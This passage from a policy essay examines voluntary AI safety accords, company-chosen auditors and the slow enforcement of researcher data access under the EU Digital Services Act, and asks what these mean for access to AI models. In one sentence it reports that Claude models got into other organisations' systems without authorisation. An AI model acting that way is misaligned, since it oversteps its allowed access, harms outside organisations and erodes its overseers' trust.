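The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord does mention that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but that is a faint threat and is not aimed at companies that fail to comply. A law based on the accord could even help the companies, because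 they would have helped to write it.

The administration has since added some pressure. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work in October with a 120-day time limit. It told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and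 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord's dates are an improvement, because on January 1 anyone will be able to ask Nvidia who its auditor is. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 30, even if it then showed the auditor only a few policy documents in the spring and kept the report private. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements with evaluators as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so the deadline may not require OpenAI to do anything new. The accord also lets each company pick its own auditor and does not provide for researchers chosen by someone else.

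Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, the accord has had an outside check from the beginning. But it has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that an auditor could turn to if a company ignored the auditor's findings.

### Whether fear of a law explains the accord

Some direct evidence suggests that AI companies have cooperated with the US government to avoid stricter measures. In May 2026, company sources told reporters that they were working with the White House on a new testing effort. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the labs saw a need to be partners with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". They had a specific reason to worry, because officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a planned executive order, and an early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory, according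 to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order Trump signed in June made review voluntary. It also shortened the review period to 30 days, from 90 in the previous version, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). This looks much like the bargain Segerson and Miceli described, with terms that reflect the industry's bargaining power. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI in May, before the order, so fear of a law may have influenced those agreements more than CAISI's lack of power would suggest.

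The evidence from the September accord is weaker. Companies signed the accord while Congress was considering legislation, which fits the idea that they wanted to make a law less likely. But the accord also followed a series of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. A company in that position might promise audits to reassure its customers even if it expected no law. The incidents also made legislation more likely, so the effects of the bad publicity and the threat of regulation are hard to separate.

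A rough calculation shows that the accord's timing is only weak evidence that fear of a law was decisive. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that it was. The chance of an accord at about this time might be 80% if fear of a law was decisive, and still 60% from the incidents alone if it wasn't. Seeing the accord should then raise the 50% to only 57%. The companies' own sources' remarks in May deserve more weight. If people at these companies were three times as likely to talk about avoiding draconian steps when fear of a law was decisive, that evidence would raise the 57% to 80%. But the sources were talking about the spring's negotiations, so it would be reasonable to discount their remarks when explaining a document that companies signed almost five months later.

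The December deadlines are also ambiguous evidence. Companies agreed to the new dates after the Senate blocked a bill, although they might have been expected to resist if they behaved well only while a bill was advancing. They may care more about reputation or goodwill than about legislation, or they may have come to fear the task force more than Congress. The dates may also have been too easy to meet to be worth resisting.

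Britain might have been a better test, because the threat of regulation disappeared there for a time. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The bill never appeared, and the plan lapsed earlier in 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models that AISI had not tested.

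The order of events fits the idea that the threat of regulation keeps companies taking part, but the White House's request to hold new models back from AISI is probably a better explanation for the missed tests. The White House dropped that request about a week before the British government proposed its new inspection powers, so the new British threat can't have restored access. If the White House had not intervened, the months after Britain's earlier plan to compel access lapsed would have shown whether developers kept giving AISI early access without that threat.

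## Whether a legal duty produces access that researchers can use

The EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data since August 2023, and to give vetted researchers access to non-public data since October 2025. By September 2026, researchers had obtained a fair amount of public data under the Act but no non-public data.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

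The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on April 30, 2024, about seven weeks after Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle. Among other things, the Commission suspected that Meta was leaving outsiders without an effective tool for monitoring elections in real time, just before the European Parliament elections in June. In May Meta added 27 live public dashboards to CrowdTangle, one for each EU country, but still closed the whole tool in August. Legal pressure gave researchers three months of better election monitoring, which was more than an appeal with 50,000 signatures had achieved.

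The Commission is still investigating. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the missing real-time tool is one of several open questions in the case, and Meta has not yet offered commitments on it that the Commission considers solid enough.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It thought the companies' procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok said that some of the Commission's demands conflicted with EU privacy law and that almost 1,000 research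 teams had already received data through its tools.

A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and the companies can read the case file, reply and propose remedies before the Commission decides (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta proposed remedies for a different part of the case, in which the Commission had criticised how hard it was to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises on reporting and complaints legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will need two clicks to report a post instead of 11 to 20 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026).

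The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision against either company on researcher access. Meta could simplify a reporting form without letting anyone see more of its data, which may explain why it settled that part first.

### Two years to fine X

X is the only platform the European Commission has fined over researcher access. The fine came in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission's first finding of non-compliance under the DSA. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) puts the total fine at €120 million, of which €40 million was for researcher access. The Commission found that X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set tight limits on how much data researchers could have and for how long, and banned researchers by contract from collecting public data themselves.

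| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Twitter announces the end of free access |
| August 2023 | The DSA's duty to open public data begins to apply |
| December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings |
| December 2025 | The Commission fines X |
| July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's plan to comply |
| January 2027 | X's deadline for carrying out the plan, with an audit to follow |

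A researcher who lost free access at the start could therefore wait almost four years to get it back.

The plan is an improvement on paper. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. But the Commission's summary doesn't mention larger quotas, and free access is of limited use to researchers who can download only a small sample. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient overall, partly because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points. X is asking the EU courts to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on X's side, as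 Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

Slow enforcement makes a fine a much weaker deterrent. Suppose that in early 2023 X had foreseen a €40 million fine three years later, thought it had an even chance of escaping it, and discounted future costs by 10% a year. The fine's expected cost would have been about €15 million, or €5 million for each year of delay. If opening its data cost more than that a year in staff time and lost sales, X would have had a financial reason to resist.

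The decision is more useful to other researchers than the fine is. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision bars platforms from using prices to restrict research and from rejecting applicants for public data because they lack a university affiliation. But this benefit came late, as the text first became public in January 2026, through a committee of the US House of Representatives, and the Commission published all 181 pages only in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

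### Asking for public data

Researchers have made similar complaints about the public-data route for three years. Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger (2024) found that application forms were often unclear and hard to find. The Commission was already asking 17 platforms how they were complying. In September 2025 the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre, described inconsistent forms, platforms that stalled requests, and poor data. A year later Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that procedures still varied widely and that some platforms were slow to answer questions, according to notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Platforms and researchers still disagreed about which data counted as public.

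The problem is hard to measure. Platforms report to the EU how many requests they receive and approve, while the Weizenbaum Institute runs a tracker that relies on researchers to report their own results. Those who have waited six months for a reply are probably more likely to fill it in than those who got their data in a week. TikTok's figure of almost 1,000 teams has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out the teams that TikTok turned away. Its approval rate would be about 90% if 1,100 teams had applied, but only about a third if 3,000 had. Neither the tracker nor TikTok's figure measures how many teams got data good enough to finish the study they had planned, which matters most.

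### The first year of vetted access

The DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, applied for non-public TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the EU opened its application portal. It filed with the Dutch regulator, which passed the application to its Irish counterpart, Coimisiún na Meán, because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán refused it 114 days later. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the application failed on five of seven counts. The regulator wanted more proof of the team's status, its independence from commercial interests and its data security, a better justification for the data and time periods requested, and a fuller account of what the team would publish.

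The regulator turned the team down on its own, before TikTok had to object to anything, so a broker with full legal powers can itself be an obstacle. Some caution was reasonable, since a leak from the first approved project would have given every platform an argument against the next one. But these researchers specialize in the DSA, and a team without that expertise, such as a group of child psychologists, would probably have found the form harder.

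*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026 and none had obtained access, although a Commission official said that approvals were getting closer. On May 19, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any requests.

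By then, the 80 working days regulators have to decide had passed for every application that was complete in May. Regulators must have refused the remaining applications, sent them back for more work or missed the deadlines. Weller's account suggests that they sent applications back, because she described several rounds of questions before a regulator would even consider approval. A legal time limit does little for applicants if it starts only when the regulator is satisfied with the paperwork.

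Applying for access takes a lot of paperwork. Bruns lists a data management plan, a privacy impact assessment and compliance with international security standards. A team that wants to compare five platforms must apply five times. Applicants must also explain why they need data they have never seen, and Weller considers the catalogues that platforms publish to help them highly superficial.

The law doesn't define "data" either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as anonymous, aggregated numbers in datasets they have already prepared. Such datasets may suit an economist but are less useful to someone who wants to read the internal discussion behind a change to Instagram's feed.

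One year is a short trial for a new procedure, and support for applicants is improving. GESIS now advises them, and the first approval should make later applications easier to write. But platforms have not yet had a chance to contest data requests. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note for platforms, points out that a company may be able to appeal in Ireland as soon as the regulator requests the data. Ireland's regulator is responsible for most of the designated platforms, so a few slow cases there could delay researchers across Europe.

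### Researchers inside and outside the EU

The DSA protects some of the researchers these companies serve and not others, so comparing the two groups is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether law preserves access. Protection depends more on the research question than on where the researcher is based. For public data, the law requires only that the work contribute to understanding risks in the EU, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X nonetheless rejected applicants from outside the EU on what it said were data protection grounds, and the Commission ruled that it could not.

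| Company | Research on risks in the EU | Research with no EU connection |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta Content Library, backed by a legal right to public data | The same library, at Meta's discretion |
| TikTok | Research tools, backed by the same right | Research tools for American academics, at TikTok's discretion |
| X | A legal right that X resisted, with free access promised by January 2027 | Ordinary paid plans |

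The best evidence that a law helps comes from X, which ended free access for everyone in 2023. The researchers who stand to regain it are those the DSA covers, and an American studying local elections in Ohio has no comparable claim. Meta treats researchers much the same whether or not the DSA covers them, and TikTok opened its tools to American academics some months before European ones. At those two companies, a simple comparison suggests that the law made little difference.

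That comparison understates the law's effect if companies extend to everyone what they built for Europe. Suppose that without the DSA, 20% of applicants everywhere would get usable data. The law raises the share to 60% for research on the EU, and to 50% for other research because the company lets those applicants use the same tool. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of ten percentage points, although the law added 40 points for research on the EU and 30 for other research. Meta's library probably works somewhat like this, since Meta designed it partly with new regulation in mind.

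Other differences could mislead in the opposite direction. Musk bought Twitter less than a year before the DSA's duty began, and much of what happened at X reflects his views and his need for revenue. X might eventually have restored free academic access without a fine, although nothing it did before December 2025 suggests it would have. European privacy law also gives companies a reason, or an excuse, to share less data about Europeans, which would make the DSA look weaker than it is. With only three companies and one unusual owner, the comparison supports only the modest conclusion that a legal duty can slowly reopen access that a hostile company has closed. It is much weaker evidence of how a cooperative company would have behaved without a legal duty.

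### Finland's health data broker

Finland's designated broker for health and social data, Findata, predates vetted-researcher access under the DSA. A 2019 law on the secondary use of these data created Findata as a permit authority within the national public health institute, and it began taking applications in 2020. A researcher who wants to link records from several hospitals with national registers applies to Findata once instead of asking each holder. If Findata grants the permit, the holders have to supply the records.

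Findata has three months to decide on a complete application and can take up to three more in difficult cases. In its early period, it received more applications than its staff could process, and many decisions came late. After Findata grants permission, the data holders must still extract the records and Findata must combine them. Researchers pay for the decision, the hours of data work and a secure computing environment, charges that a pharmaceutical company can afford more easily than a doctoral student can.

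The most serious complaint was about the security requirements. Since May 2022 researchers have had to analyse the data in an environment that has passed an audit against Finnish requirements. Many said this raised their costs and kept Finnish records out of international studies, because their foreign partners had no approved environment. Findata runs an approved environment, but that doesn't help a consortium that needs to pool records from six countries in one place. In 2023 a new Finnish government promised to revise the law to make research easier.

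Findata had an easier job than an AI broker would have. Most of its data holders are public bodies with no product to protect or launch date to meet, and their records stay useful for decades. Researchers still faced delays, fees and security rules that some projects could not satisfy. An AI broker should expect the same problems even if no developer tries to obstruct it.

If an AI broker has too few staff to keep up with applications, the wait grows every year. Suppose a broker receives 200 applications a year, each takes 60 hours to vet, and a caseworker has 1,500 working hours a year. The broker needs eight caseworkers. If ministers pay for only four, it can process 100 applications a year, and after one year the other 100 are waiting. Someone who applies then will wait a year, and someone who applies twelve months later will wait two.

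### What would go wrong with AI

OpenAI will have to meet the DSA's main duties for ChatGPT, its main product, from December 2026. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August, and these duties start four months after designation. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a commentary from late 2025, had called language models a blind spot in the law and asked for it to cover them.

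Vetted researchers will be able to request OpenAI's records on matters such as how often European teenagers discuss self-harm with ChatGPT, or how its answers about an election differ between languages. They could learn a good deal about the effects of a released product. But the law gives them a right to data, which probably doesn't extend to testing an unreleased model or training a copy of it on new examples. The public-data rule may also offer little, since most conversations with ChatGPT are private.

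Delay would hurt AI research more than it hurts social media research. A historian of the 2024 European elections can still use Facebook posts from that year in 2027. If the DSA Observatory's application had been for access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was then a month old, the refusal would have come in February 2026. A second attempt of the same length would have brought an answer in June, and Anthropic was releasing Opus 5.5 by September. Research on Sonnet 4.5 might still reveal something about how models of that kind behave, but it would come too late to affect that release.

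Litigation mostly adds to the delay. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando both lost their first challenges to designation under the DSA and have appealed. Amazon also won an interim order that excused it from publishing information about its advertisers. A higher court overturned the order about six months later, by which time a frontier model would no longer be new. In Britain, Meta, TikTok and X are similarly challenging the data demands of Ofcom, the communications regulator. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called the demands the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. A law for AI could limit the delay by keeping access open during an appeal and banning publication until the court rules.

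Legislators can shorten deadlines and pre-approve institutions, but thin access, where researchers get too little technical support, is harder to fix. It is probably the worst failure for deep research on models. A developer could supply an account on time, with the right model and no filters, and still leave researchers stuck because nobody explained how the internal tools worked or why half the test runs had crashed. Social media researchers can often work with a plain table of posts, while someone examining a model's internal states may need an engineer's help every day.

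A law can require some of that help. It could make each developer name a technical contact, answer questions within two working days and offer researchers the tools its own staff use for similar work. The X case suggests that regulators can enforce this sort of rule to a point, since the decision, according to Digital Watch, criticised X's limited staffing for access requests. An inspector can count the people assigned and time their replies, but can't check whether an engineer volunteers a fact that would save the researchers a month.

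The EU's AI Act is too new to provide evidence on any of this, because the Commission's power to demand access to general-purpose models has applied only since August 2026. The Commission took 27 months from the start of the DSA's duties to issue its first fine under that law. At the same pace, its first AI Act fine would come in November 2028.

### A floor, or a replacement for goodwill

Developers currently tell evaluators things that no statute would have required them to write down. Opponents of a legal duty can reasonably worry that compulsion would end this, because lawyers may then insist on handling every exchange. CrowdTangle gives this worry some support, since its replacement, designed more with regulation in mind, excludes for-profit newsrooms. But Meta was already neglecting CrowdTangle before the DSA became law, so not much of the blame belongs to the DSA.

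A legal duty could also discourage voluntary access by making it a precedent for other requests. Suppose OpenAI lets METR read the records of a training run. A broker could then demand the same records for a university team, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that sharing them was impossible. Knowing this, OpenAI might refuse METR in the first place. Legislators could reduce this risk by specifying that voluntary access for one evaluator does not by itself entitle others to the same access. The broker would lose a useful precedent, but METR would be more likely to keep its access.

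Developers would still get most of what they gain from evaluators, such as free expertise and credibility, if the law required them to give access. This is a reason to expect that a legal duty would mostly guarantee a minimum level of the cooperation evaluators already receive, while making conversations somewhat less candid. The researchers a broker would serve have less to lose, because a linguist or psychologist at a university usually has no desk inside the company, no approved list of employees to interview and no relationship with the company that a law could damage.
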